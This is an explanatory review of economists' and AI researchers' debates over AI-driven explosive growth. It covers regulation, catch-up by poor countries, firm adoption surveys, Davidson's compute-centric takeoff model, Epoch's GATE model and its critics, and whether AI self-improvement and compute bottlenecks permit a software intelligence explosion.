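Erdil and Besiroglu considered how a government might deliberately slow AI, for example by restricting the largest training runs, requiring human supervision in hospitals and courtrooms, or using copyright law to keep data from developers. AI's dependence on huge data centres makes such control easier than it seemed a decade earlier. But training a system of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so a lasting ban would have to cover smaller and smaller computers. They compared the likely outcome to nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They judged it "unlikely" (which they define as a probability of 10–33%) that regulation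 would block explosive growth. Besiroglu later said that regulation might delay it by several years. He thought that if anything stopped it altogether, it would be a ban on large training runs imposed before people had seen what AI could do for growth.

Their main historical evidence is Britain, which once banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, workers left illegally and people smuggled out machines and blueprints, until Britain gave up the bans. This shows how hard it is for a country to keep a profitable technology from foreigners who want it. Jones worried about people who don't want the technology in their own workplaces, and the British bans provide little evidence about them.

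### Would one willing country be enough?

Davidson's best answer to political resistance is competition between regions. If just one region let AI and robots automate its economy, he argued, its output would grow explosively. Other regions would then copy it, or it would come to dominate the world economy.

One fast-growing region could raise world growth, but it would take time. Suppose the region grows by 30% a year and the rest of the world by 3%. A region that starts with a quarter of world output will produce half of it within about five years, while one that starts with 1% will need about twenty. World growth at that point is still only 16.5%, the average of the two rates. For world growth to exceed 30%, the region itself would have to grow faster than 30%.

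A small region would also have to buy most of what it needed from countries that had chosen to go slowly. Besiroglu noted that a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that essentially one company makes the chips. Governments able to cut off those supplies could stop a small country from racing ahead, but would find it much harder to stop a large one. Davidson took the idea further in 2025 in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, which considered whether the leader in AI could come to dominate without aggression. He set aside the possibility that others would intervene by force. That is a large omission, because their reasons to intervene would be strongest when the leader started to pull away.

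Countries that fell behind might not copy the leader, either. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Davidson's argument still holds if countries don't copy the leader, since it needs only one of its two outcomes to happen. But the other outcome, in which one region dominates, is the one that other governments would try hardest to prevent.

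### Could poor countries simply catch up?

Jones used the same gap to argue directly against Davidson. Most people live in countries where consumption is at least five to twenty times lower than in the richest, though the technology to do better already exists. Jones argued that bad government can keep out AI just as it can keep out tractors and reliable electricity.

Davidson had hoped that raising everyone to the living standards of today's rich would not take much new infrastructure. That is hard to accept, since rich people use many more houses, cars and flights than the average person, and the extra houses, cars and planes would have to be built. Jones objected that AI is not an obvious cure for corruption, civil conflict or weak property rights. It is also unclear why AI would remove the poverty that persists inside rich countries.

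Davidson answered that part of the gap comes from a shortage of skills, which AI could supply. Skilled people who move to poor countries earn nearly as much there as in rich ones, which suggests more skilled labour would raise output. But these migrants are few and often work in the best-run organisations, so their pay is weak evidence of what a country could produce with millions of AI experts and the same government.

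Besiroglu cited as an example of fast catch-up East Asia, where several economies achieved double-digit growth. Clancy accepted that this made another acceleration somewhat more likely, but noted that nobody attributes East Asia's growth to a sudden influx of intelligence.

Jones found a single decade of 30% growth more plausible than a long run of it, because a century at that rate would multiply income about 250 billion times, which he considered practically a singularity. He later told Understanding AI, in *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, that robots able to match people physically and mentally could bring "really rapid growth". He and Davidson still disagreed about how long such growth would last and how likely such robots were.

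### What odds did they give?

Clancy and Besiroglu both assumed AI that could do most or all human tasks, and asked whether growth would then run for at least ten years at ten or more times its average over the past century. Besiroglu put the chance at 65% and Clancy at 10–20%.

Clancy's strongest argument was that small delays add up. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks", with raw materials holding back one industry, missing data another and licensing rules a third. No single bottleneck would stop explosive growth, but together they would keep AI from taking over tasks quickly. History also supports his view, since more than a century of automation has not sped up American growth.

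Besiroglu thought AI would break this pattern. Earlier machines each automated a small part of production, and firms had to make many expensive changes around them. AI that matched people at every task could take over many tasks at once with fewer changes, and companies could expand it just by buying more computing power. By the end of the debate he had widened his estimate to 25–75%, though in the later interview he put it at about 75%.

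The review he wrote with Erdil weighs the objections one by one:

- **Regulation.** Unlikely to block explosive growth, for the reasons above.
- **Physical inputs.** Also unlikely. They started from a 40% chance that some scarce input would intervene, because a shortage of labour had halted the last acceleration, then lowered it. Cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of the earth's habitable land. If land use had to rise in line with output, there would still be room for about 16 years of 30% growth.
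- **Slow automation.** Unlikely again, but one of the more convincing objections. If robots took many decades longer to develop than office software, the gains might be spread too thinly. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that 30–40 years was about the longest plausible gap, and that the last tasks to be automated would bring the largest gains.

If each of these had a 10–33% chance of blocking explosive growth, and they were independent, the chance that at least one would block it would be 27–70%. Erdil and Besiroglu think they are related, because very capable AI would help to overcome all of them, which makes the combined chance smaller. Given AI that can do nearly everything, they judged explosive growth "about as likely as not", or 33–66%. They called any estimate below 20% unreasonably low, which would exclude nearly all of Clancy's range. Their figures are still personal judgements sorted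 into bands, and Clancy argued that nobody can list all the obstacles in advance.

### How fast are firms adopting AI?

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 give early evidence on the speed of adoption, although today's AI can't yet do most jobs. The number of users has risen quickly. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. The figure jumped to about 18% when the Census Bureau widened its question to cover any business function. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison 2026).

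Other measures are higher because they count different things. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, a figure that covers only customers of the payments company Ramp, according to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026).

Firms use AI much less deeply than these figures suggest. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data, found that 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the past three years. The executives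 expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year.

This is some evidence against Besiroglu's view that AI needs few changes to existing work. Firms can buy access to AI in an afternoon, but most have yet to reorganise around it. The evidence would be stronger if the surveys covered AI that could take over whole jobs, since firms would have more reason to reorganise for that. The surveys also can't show how much workers would resist, because few have had a reason to. In the Census survey that Tabarrok describes, 95.7% of firms said that AI had not changed their number of employees.

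The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the share of working-age people using AI at over half in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, but under 10% in many poorer economies. Poorer countries are again adopting a new technology more slowly, even though AI software is far cheaper to spread than airports or power stations.

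## How did economists judge the models that forecast AI progress from computing power?

Clancy, Besiroglu and Erdil all assumed an AI that could do most human work. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked how suddenly such AI might arrive. He measured takeoff from the point when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks to the point when it could readily take over all of them. "Readily" means that companies could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority, and that the world has enough chips to replace everyone doing those tasks. Takeoff could therefore end before companies had replaced any workers.

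### How Davidson's model works

Davidson assumes that, even with the algorithms of 2020, some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AI that could do all cognitive tasks. His median guess is 10^36 calculations, about 300 billion times as many as in a training run of 3 × 10^24 that had already taken place. He splits effective compute into three factors:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × calculations per dollar × dollars spent on training

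The model then runs in a circle:

1. Companies train AI with more effective compute, and it can do a larger share of tasks.
2. AI does some of the economy's work, so output rises and companies spend more on training the next system.
3. AI does some of the research on chips, so a dollar buys more calculations.
4. AI does some of the research on algorithms, so each calculation achieves more.
5. Effective compute rises faster, and the circle starts again.

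The length of takeoff depends on how much effective compute has to grow and how fast it grows. Davidson's best guess is that it has to grow 10,000-fold, though he finds anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible. His talk slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, list reasons for both ends of the range. Brain size seems to have a large effect on intelligence in people and animals, so a modest increase might be enough. But a much larger one might be needed because the economy contains a huge variety of tasks, and AI is much better suited to some than to others.

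For the speed, the slides compare the recent past with his guess for takeoff:

| What raises effective compute | Yearly increase in the last decade | Yearly increase during takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| More spending on training | × 3.2 | × 2 |
| Cheaper calculations | × 1.3 | × 1.6 |
| Better algorithms | × 2.5 | × 6.3 |
| All three together | × 10 | × 20 |

Spending grows more slowly during takeoff because companies reach the limits of their budgets and the world's chip supply, but AI's help with research more than makes up for this. If effective compute rose 20-fold each year, it would cross a 3,000-fold gap, the median in the slides, in just under three years. Davidson's aggressive guesses give six months, and his conservative ones give 16 years.

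The full model gives a similar answer. With a 10,000-fold gap and only people doing research, takeoff lasts about 12 years. Letting AI do part of the research and raise output cuts that to five years. When Epoch ran the model many times with randomly chosen inputs, the median takeoff lasted about three years, partly because many runs had a smaller gap. Takeoff lasted less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than 12 years in another tenth. Davidson's own range is wider, with a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than four months and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 20 years.

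### What Davidson borrowed from growth economics

The equations for chips and algorithms follow Chad Jones's semi-endogenous growth theory. The formula for partial automation, which treats tasks as complements, is also standard among growth economists. This formula produces the cut from 12 years to five.

Davidson's takeoff model also limits how much AI can add to output. According to his full *Takeoff speeds report*, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed the same. The model therefore includes a version of the bottleneck that Ben Jones and Vollrath thought he had underrated in 2021.

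The model still gives explosive growth. The slides include the median time that GWP takes to double at different points before full automation:

| Years until AI could automate every task | Time for GWP to double | Same pace as yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 170% |

In Davidson's model, growth passes 30% about two years before AI could do everything. The model assumes that companies deploy each AI system as soon as researchers develop it, which Davidson lists as a limitation. The delays that Ben Jones and Clancy described would slow this growth more than AI itself. Davidson expected economic signs to lag behind dangerous abilities, so he relied mainly on measures of what AI can do and treated GDP as secondary.

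### Few economists examined it

No economist seems to have published a review of Davidson's 2023 report comparable to the four public reviews of his 2021 report. Davidson thanks 27 people for feedback on the 2023 report. Two of them, Korinek and Growiec, were established academic economists. Another, Basil Halperin, had co-written a paper on what interest rates imply about the arrival of transformative AI. Davidson had thanked seven academic economists in the 2021 report.

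The discussion took place mostly among people who work on AI risk. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) hosted a talk by Davidson in March 2023, according to its *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Ben Garfinkel, who had criticised the ancient data behind Roodman's curve, chaired the talk. The blogger Scott Alexander explained the forecast to a wider audience in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. With Davidson's encouragement, Trent Kannegieter posted a critique that gave five arguments for expecting advanced AI later. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *What a Compute Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff* called Davidson's work "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

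The most likely reason for the difference is that the two reports depend on different kinds of knowledge. In 2021 Davidson made claims about growth theory, which the people who had written that theory could check. The 2023 answer depends most on how much more effective compute AI needs to go from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them. Economists have no special knowledge of that, so their silence doesn't mean they accepted the forecast.

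### A model with an investor in it

Epoch built *GATE* in 2025 partly to get people in the two fields talking. Its core contributors included the economist Andrei Potlogea of the University of Edinburgh, as well as Erdil, Besiroglu and other Epoch staff. As in Davidson's model, effective compute determines which tasks AI can do, and companies can increase it by buying more chips, improving chips or improving algorithms. Better algorithms make every existing chip more productive at once, while a better chip design helps only those who buy new chips.

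In the model, AI takes over a larger share of tasks with each tenfold increase in effective compute, until it can do them all. The computing power that replaces one person on a task counts as one "digital worker". More training lets AI do new tasks, while more computing power for running it puts more digital workers on the tasks it can already do.

The last step turns this work into output:

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

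T combines all the tasks that people and AI do, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, F is land and natural resources, and A is technology. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61 by default, and users can set it from 0.17 to 0.83. Land's exponent, μ, is zero by default, so land doesn't affect growth unless a user changes the exponent.

Davidson's model assumes a pace at which investment in AI rises. In GATE, an imaginary planner chooses investment to maximize a typical household's satisfaction from consumption over its future, giving less weight to later years. Each year the planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, research on chips and research on algorithms, and divides the chips between training AI and running it.

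Investing quickly costs more. At the default settings, adding a fraction x to the stock of ordinary capital in one year costs

x + x²/2

as a fraction of that stock. Adding 10% costs 10.5%, adding 30% costs 34.5%, and doubling the stock in a year costs 150%. This makes a very fast expansion wasteful, though the planner can still choose it if the rewards are large enough.

### Results that Epoch did not believe

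In June 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho 2025) described a default simulation in which the world economy grew 23% in 2027. In the model, growth could pass 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it had automated 50–70%. Potlogea and Ho called the 2027 figure extremely unlikely and said only the model's broad lessons deserved attention.

One of those lessons was that bottlenecks had held back growth less than they expected. Growth can be this fast in GATE even though its tasks are complements. Suppose that AI does unlimited amounts of a share f of all tasks, the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and ordinary capital grows in line with output. Starting from an economy without AI, GATE's production formula then gives

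rise in output = 1 / (1 − f)^(1/(1 − elasticity))

The table compares GATE's default elasticity with the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use:

| Share of tasks that AI takes over | Output rises by, at an elasticity of 0.61 | Output rises by, at an elasticity of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | × 2.5 | × 1.7 |
| 50% | × 5.8 | × 2.7 |
| 70% | × 21 | × 5.6 |

If AI took over 30% of tasks within five years, output would grow by 20% a year at the higher elasticity and by 11% at the lower one, both far above today's rate. But at the 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti estimate for past automation, machines would need 21 years to take over 30% of tasks. The 2.5-fold rise in output at the higher elasticity would then add only about 4% a year. GATE therefore differs from their model as much in how quickly AI takes over tasks as in how badly the remaining tasks hold back the rest.

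Epoch also built three optional frictions to slow the model down:

- **Lost benefits of research.** Companies invest less because they don't capture all the gains from what they discover.
- **Uncertainty.** Investors give even odds that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks.
- **No retraining.** Workers whose tasks AI takes over never find other work.

With all three included, growth is 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks. That is about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the last century. Growth still becomes explosive at around full automation.

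The other lesson was that the planner would spend $25 trillion on AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of the world's output and 50 times the $500 billion promised for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so the planner gains enormously from bringing forward the date when machines can do all their work. Accounting for the lost benefits of research and the uncertainty lowers the spending only to about 15% of world output.

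Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they admit that they can't fully explain the gap and that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. That last possibility deserves more weight than they give it. Investors have their own money at stake, and a model that implies spending 50 times as much as a famously large project probably underestimates the cost or uncertainty of automation.

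### What Golub thought of it

Epoch AI published two detailed reviews of GATE, one of them by Ben Golub, an economist at Northwestern University. Golub called the model an impressive achievement. He thought it would become a benchmark for how economists represent technical progress in AI, and he knew of no earlier work that had separated improvements to new chips from improvements to all chips. He also praised Epoch for taking bottlenecks seriously, unlike many technology leaders. He recommended publication after revisions and could imagine the paper in a general economics journal or a leading macroeconomics journal.

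His only real disagreement was with describing AI as labour that an economy can accumulate. He argued that companies accumulate algorithms and chips, while the "workers" are copies of a program that people switch on and off. This changes the description more than the results, since either way machines supply work that used to depend on population.

Golub was more worried about the fixed elasticity between tasks. AI that does routine work for an experienced lawyer makes that lawyer more valuable at first, but it might later supervise or replace the lawyer. He thought many of the model's broad predictions could change if the elasticity varied over time or across the economy. He also questioned the assumption that the world underinvests in AI research, because companies don't pay for harms such as loss of control over weapons or political instability. A planner who counted those harms might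 choose to go more slowly.

Golub said that he couldn't have explained the paper's main idea to a colleague on the way to the car park. In Epoch AI's *How Close Is AI to Taking My Job*, a staff member later made a similar complaint, noting that GATE has over forty parameters and calling its method of solution "clunky". With so many parameters, it is difficult to tell which assumption produces a given result.

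Chad Jones, Tyler Cowen and Korinek also gave feedback, according to the acknowledgements. Their comments don't seem to be public, so we know only that these prominent economists were willing to look at the model.

### Two economists play with the settings

The most searching public criticism from economists came from a podcast that Epoch did not commission, in which Seth Benzell of Chapman University and Andrey Fradkin of Boston University went through the model piece by piece. Benzell and Fradkin (2025), in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, both began by putting the odds of 20% world growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. By the end, Fradkin had barely changed his mind and Benzell was slightly less convinced. Benzell reasoned that perhaps a quarter of work could be automated without new physical equipment, and that AI would have to take over all of it almost at once to produce such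 growth.

Economists objected most to the link between effective compute and the share of tasks that AI can do. Nobody knows how much computing power full automation needs, or how early in the process AI takes over most tasks. Fradkin changed one of these settings and found the surge in growth moved by a year. Benzell entered the largest requirement the website allowed, 10^41 calculations against a default of 10^36, and still got 10% growth by 2030. He thought a useful model should at least allow for the possibility of no takeoff. This is a strong objection, because the table above shows how much depends on the speed of automation.

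Benzell also found it absurd to use the same elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, from clipping a hedge to pouring a latte. Most pairs may be easy to substitute, but he thought a few close complements hold back the economy, so he advised users to choose a low elasticity. He also criticised the planner, because if AI did all the work, income that now goes to workers would go to the owners of machines, who might save a different fraction of it. A year earlier, Benzell had told Besiroglu that users should be able to set the saving rate.

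Some of their objections suggested that the forecast was too low. GATE holds technology outside AI constant, so AI never invents a better engine or runs a factory more efficiently, but Benzell thought that AI would be most useful for improving work that machines already do. Epoch had left out these improvements partly because they would make consumption infinite under many settings, and the model's planner could not compare futures with infinite consumption.

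Benzell and Fradkin concluded that GATE was a poor tool for prediction but useful for communication between technologists and economists, because it makes each side's assumptions visible. Golub had earlier reached much the same view, calling the equations "a starting point to argue about".

### One good for everyone

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, complained in *On Not Feeling the AGI* that GATE ignores regulatory, legal and social frictions. He thought these were what people most needed to understand if no takeoff was coming. A LessWrong comment on the post made a deeper objection, that GATE has many tasks but in effect only one consumption good, which all the tasks together produce. That is equivalent to having many goods that replace each other perfectly, so people can never be short of one while they have plenty of another. In the commenter's view, this design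 rules out the Baumol effect, in which spending shifts towards sectors where productivity grows slowly.

The complaint is only partly right, because GATE does include bottlenecks between tasks. But those bottlenecks disappear once AI can do every task, and growth then becomes explosive even with Epoch's frictions switched on. Bottlenecks between goods, such as Ben Jones's slow trips across town, could remain after full automation, and people would then spend a growing share of their money on whatever was still scarce.

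Defenders of explosive growth can reply that the Baumol effect pulls overall growth down only to the pace of the slowest essential sector, which may itself be high. In the earlier example, good A improved by 50% a year and good B by 10%, and overall growth fell from 30% to 12% in twenty years. If B had improved by 30% a year, overall growth would have started at 40% and never fallen below 30%.

Although GATE models only a single good, it can still give roughly the right answer if AI and robots raise the output of every important good by 30% a year. That is conceivable for goods limited only by labour, since the model's digital workers could work in nursing homes as well as factories if they had suitable bodies. It is much less likely for goods that depend on land, a particular person's attention or the time a bone takes to heal. GATE can't test this because it has no slow-growing sectors.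 Epoch concedes in *GATE* that adding goods that are harder to automate could strengthen Baumol effects.

Another difficulty is that models with only one good cannot account for the effect of new goods. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell imagines an advance that lets machines make everything people would otherwise have produced and also introduces a new good. As in his string quartet example, GDP growth could then rise or fall, depending on how much people spend on the new good and how fast its supply grows.

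Potlogea and Ho say they find it very difficult to rationalise the views of highly confident sceptics, whom they regard as dominant in the economics profession. But they define extreme scepticism as putting the chance that growth above 30% will be possible this century at less than 1%, and Clancy's estimate of 10–20% is well above that. Their criticism applies better to Vollrath, who put the chance of such growth in gross world product at roughly zero even with full automation. His reasons concern what people would want to buy, which is the part of the economy that GATE represents most simply.

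### Too slow for an AI researcher

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote the other review that Epoch published. After about three hours with the paper, he wrote in *Comments from Ryan* that GATE seemed to improve on earlier models in modeling how AI's earnings fund new chip factories. Otherwise he struggled to see what it added to Davidson's model. GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was less aggressive than his own median expectation, and he couldn't find settings that matched his views.

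Greenblatt's main objection was that GATE in effect ignores AI that works faster or better than people. He asked how quickly research on algorithms runs into limits, how much better AI becomes at research as companies train it on more computing power, and whether very capable AI could build chip factories faster or do without them. He called the model's assumptions on these points fatal. Potlogea and Ho accept that a rapid burst of progress from software alone, the feature that many AI researchers consider most important, can't happen in GATE as people usually imagine it. In the model, algorithms can become many times more efficient in a year only if the world economy grows by something like 1,000% in that year.

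GATE's developers count criticism from both directions as a reason to take its results seriously. This isn't persuasive, because the economists and AI researchers are disputing different numbers. Benzell and Fradkin mostly doubt that better AI would raise output so soon, while Greenblatt doubts that better AI would take so long to produce still better AI. Both could be right, in which case AI would improve faster than it does in GATE and the economy would grow more slowly. GATE can't easily represent this outcome, because its AI progress depends on a growing economy to pay for more chips.

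## Can AI that improves AI overcome diminishing returns to research?

Greenblatt objected to GATE, arguing that AI could improve itself without the economy growing first. In the software feedback loop, AI systems that do research find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more of these systems, which then find still better algorithms. Economists see two obstacles. Each discovery may be harder than the last, and something that AI can't supply, such as human judgement or computing power for experiments, may become a bottleneck.

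### When does a feedback loop speed up?

Take the earlier research equation, in which the growth rate is c × R / A^d and a higher d means stronger diminishing returns. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, so research effort, R, rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes c × A^(1−d). If y is software efficiency, in units that make c equal to 1, then

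dy/dt = y^(1−b), where b = d − 1

Dividing by y gives the growth rate, y^(−b). Growth slows as software improves if b is above zero, is steady if b is zero, and explodes only if b is below zero.

Most of this literature expresses the same test in terms of the returns to research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Since r equals 1/d, b is below zero when r is above 1. For the American economy, r is about 0.32, so a loop with those returns would soon fizzle out. But Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that returns in AI software could be high enough for the loop to accelerate.

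As Epoch AI explains, researchers can estimate r from past progress. If algorithms improved faster than the research effort behind them grew, r was above 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI collects several such estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess, which makes b about 0.2, and 1.89 for language models, which makes b about −0.5. The table shows how progress changes in each case when both start at a 2.7-fold improvement a year. That is close to the threefold rate that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues use for recent progress in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

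| Years | Software efficiency if b = 0.2 | If b = 0 | If b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 243 | 22,000 | |

Even when diminishing returns win, software improves 243-fold in ten years, so a loop that fails the test can still change a great deal.

The estimates can't settle which case applies. Four of the six ranges Tadepalli lists extend from below 1 to above 1, including his own, which has a central value of 1.07. He gets that value by dividing a 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency by the growth in AI companies' staff, about 2.4-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also count the chips researchers use for experiments, which raises the growth in research effort to about threefold a year. With that growth rate, Tadepalli's efficiency figure gives 0.84.

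### When research in one field helps another

Things other than better software also make AI researchers more plentiful. Davidson examined these wider connections with two economists, Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, and with Thomas Houlden. Their 2026 paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, models an economy as a network of research fields in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research in every field. Growth explodes if these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

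A small example shows why links between fields matter. Suppose that there are only two fields, software and chips, that AI does all the research in both, and that spending on chips stays constant. The supply of AI researchers is then software efficiency multiplied by the computing power a dollar buys. When research effort doubles, software doubles 0.83 times, using the chess estimate, and chips double 0.32 times, using the economy-wide one. Together they double the supply of AI researchers 1.15 times. Neither field could sustain the loop alone, but the two together can, because their returns add up:

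r for software + r for chips > 1

If AI did only part of the chip research, it would add less. At 5%, it would add about 0.016, which is enough only if software is already very close to 1. The effect can be larger in richer models, because each field may help many others and the extra output funds more research.

In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate 5% of research in other sectors. Output becomes infinite within six years. They found that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough, a condition whose importance the comparison of GATE with Jones and Tonetti's model showed. The simulation also assumes that AI can do all software research, which today's systems can't.

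An earlier Forethought piece, which drew on Halperin and Houlden's mathematics, put the odds that each loop could keep progress accelerating by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. One reason to give chip production the highest odds is that building another factory takes no new ideas. But factories take years to build, so this loop would run far more slowly than the software one.

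### Research tasks that AI can't do

In the simple software loop, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore modeled research as a set of tasks, as Aghion, Jones and Jones had modeled the economy, and found that a software explosion requires two conditions.

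AI has to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do, because otherwise taking on new tasks only spreads the same chips more thinly. It also has to keep taking over new tasks, or the ones left to people will limit the overall pace. Rapid progress in one of these can't make up for failure in the other.

Tadepalli measured AI's spread to new tasks using METR's data on the length of tasks, in skilled human working time, that AI completes half the time. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, he calculated that with each doubling, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the work that people still do. He attributed 46% of the progress to software and the rest to growing computing power. For this condition, he calculated returns of 3.45, well above the 1 needed for an explosion.

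That figure assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks, the same as in GATE. It falls to about 1.9 at Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, and to about 1.35 if tasks can't replace each other at all. So on these data, the human tasks disappear fast enough even with severe bottlenecks.

The weak point is the data. Tadepalli's figures imply that software progress alone removes almost 70% of the remaining human work in AI research every year, against the 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti estimated for the whole of American business. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a clear test of success, unlike much of a researcher's work. METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Epoch AI has begun work on a more direct measure, a list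 of more than sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and software progress exploded in 49% of them. He warns that this figure is not a probability, because the inputs are too uncertain. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest gains, so better measurements of efficiency would reduce the uncertainty most.

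### Does AI research need more chips?

Tadepalli left out one possible bottleneck, the computing power needed to test ideas. Even with a million tireless researchers, an AI company could run only as many experiments at a time as its chips allowed. As ideas get harder to find, each new idea may also take more experiments.

Economists can express this with the formula they use for labour and machines, replacing labour with thinking and machines with chips. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and chips is below 1, software progress has a maximum speed, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how clever they become. Epoch's researchers cited an estimate of 0.7 for American factories, which they thought was low enough to stop a software explosion almost as soon as it began.

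Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculated the maximum speeds assuming that chips and thinking matter equally today. He treated that assumption as the less important one, but it makes a large difference. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries are only about a third of the cost of developing a leading model, so the last column of the table gives chips a weight of two thirds.

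| Elasticity between chips and thinking | Maximum speed, if the two matter equally | Maximum speed, if chips count for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's | 1.5 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Davidson thought the elasticity in AI research was most likely between 0.83 and 1, for several reasons. Economists usually measure substitution when the ratio of workers to machines changes about twofold, whereas AI might multiply the number of researchers by thousands. Their estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cited, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would speed up about sixfold if all their colleagues were as good as the best one.

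Substituting labour for capital also gets easier with time. Chad Jones suggested in 2003 that firms with plenty of labour and few machines eventually invent ways of working that suit that mix. Davidson thought fast-thinking AI might reorganise its research in days or weeks.

Davidson's best argument is that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on systems of a given ability. One possible objection is that researchers learn much only from experiments close in size to the largest systems. Davidson answered that the largest systems have grown faster than the supply of chips, so the world's chips can run far fewer of these experiments than ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving.

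Some evidence counts against relying on small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for the basic stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest systems but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If better algorithms help mainly when run on more chips, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might discover many they can't use. Cunningham and colleagues note that the gap could also have arisen because companies looked for algorithms suited to large systems, expecting to keep building larger ones.

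Davidson's argument from the maximum speeds is weaker. He found it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress less than tenfold, so he rejected the lower elasticities. This is an intuition about the question in dispute, though he based it partly on talks with AI researchers. He also thought that elasticities between 0.83 and 1 would give similar results early on. But with a thousand times as much thinking and his equal weights, progress would be 32 times as fast at an elasticity of 1 and 10 times as fast at 0.83, a threefold difference.

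He gave a 10–40% chance that software alone would raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, a much higher bar than starting to accelerate.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the only direct estimate of how well chips can substitute for researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic version, the two are substitutes, so there is no maximum speed of progress. When they allowed for the growing size of the leading systems, the two became complements. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give teams random amounts of staff and computing power or, as a cheaper option, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

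### What AI does in research now

In his 2021 review, Ben Jones doubted that machine learning was close to general cognitive ability. AI has since become a substantial help in research. Cunningham and colleagues gathered evidence that AI systems generally beat people at improving well-defined pieces of AI software, even when the people get 8 to 40 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time when choosing what to do next in AI research, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. But AI systems still often fail at complex debugging.

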